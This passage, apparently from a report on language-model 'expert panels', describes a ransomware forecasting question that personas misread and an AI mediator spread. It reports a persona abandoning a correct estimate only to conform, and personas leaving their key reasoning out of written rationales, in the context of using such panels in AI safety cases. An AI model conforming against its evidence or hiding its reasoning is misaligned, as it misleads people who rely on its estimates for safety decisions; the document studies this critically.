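The mediator did harm on one question in the ransomware study. According to the experts' worksheet, 30 percent of victims pay, and the average payment among those who pay is $550,000. The question was meant to be about the average amount paid, and the human experts read it that way. Four of the five personas on each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000.

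On Claude's panel, the fifth persona gave the right estimate for the least capable AI model, $575,000. The mediator reported that estimates ranged from $170,000 to $575,000, with a mean of $254,000, and that one expert was notably higher. The fifth persona then cut its estimate to $275,000 because it "was an outlier on the high side". The corresponding persona on GPT-5.1's panel kept its estimate and explained that the others were probably mixing the size of a ransom with the chance of payment.

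Exchange exposed misreadings like this one in the tram example and on the Great Barrier Reef, but here it spread the misreading to the one panellist who had avoided it. Claude's personas did the multiplication in their private reasoning and left it out of their written rationales, so the mediator could not have passed on the cause. The outlier saw only how far its forecast was from the others. A human facilitator would have asked both sides how they got their numbers.

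Lorenz and Fritz found the problem by reading the models' reasoning. They reworded the question and ran it again, and every persona's first estimate was then within 6 percent of $550,000. As in the reef study, better wording removed an apparent disagreement between experts.

### Simulated panels in safety cases

Researchers have proposed using such panels to help decide whether an AI system is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) use a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models to assign probabilities to the individual claims in a safety case. They see this as more reproducible, and potentially more transparent, than asking human experts.

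Reproducible estimates can still be consistently wrong, and even small errors matter in this application. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, in which seven components all had to hold. To be 95 percent confident in the whole, they needed 99.3 percent confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If another model's ratings were 4.4 points lower for each component, which was the remaining gap between Lorenz and Fritz's two panels, confidence in the whole would drop to 69 percent.
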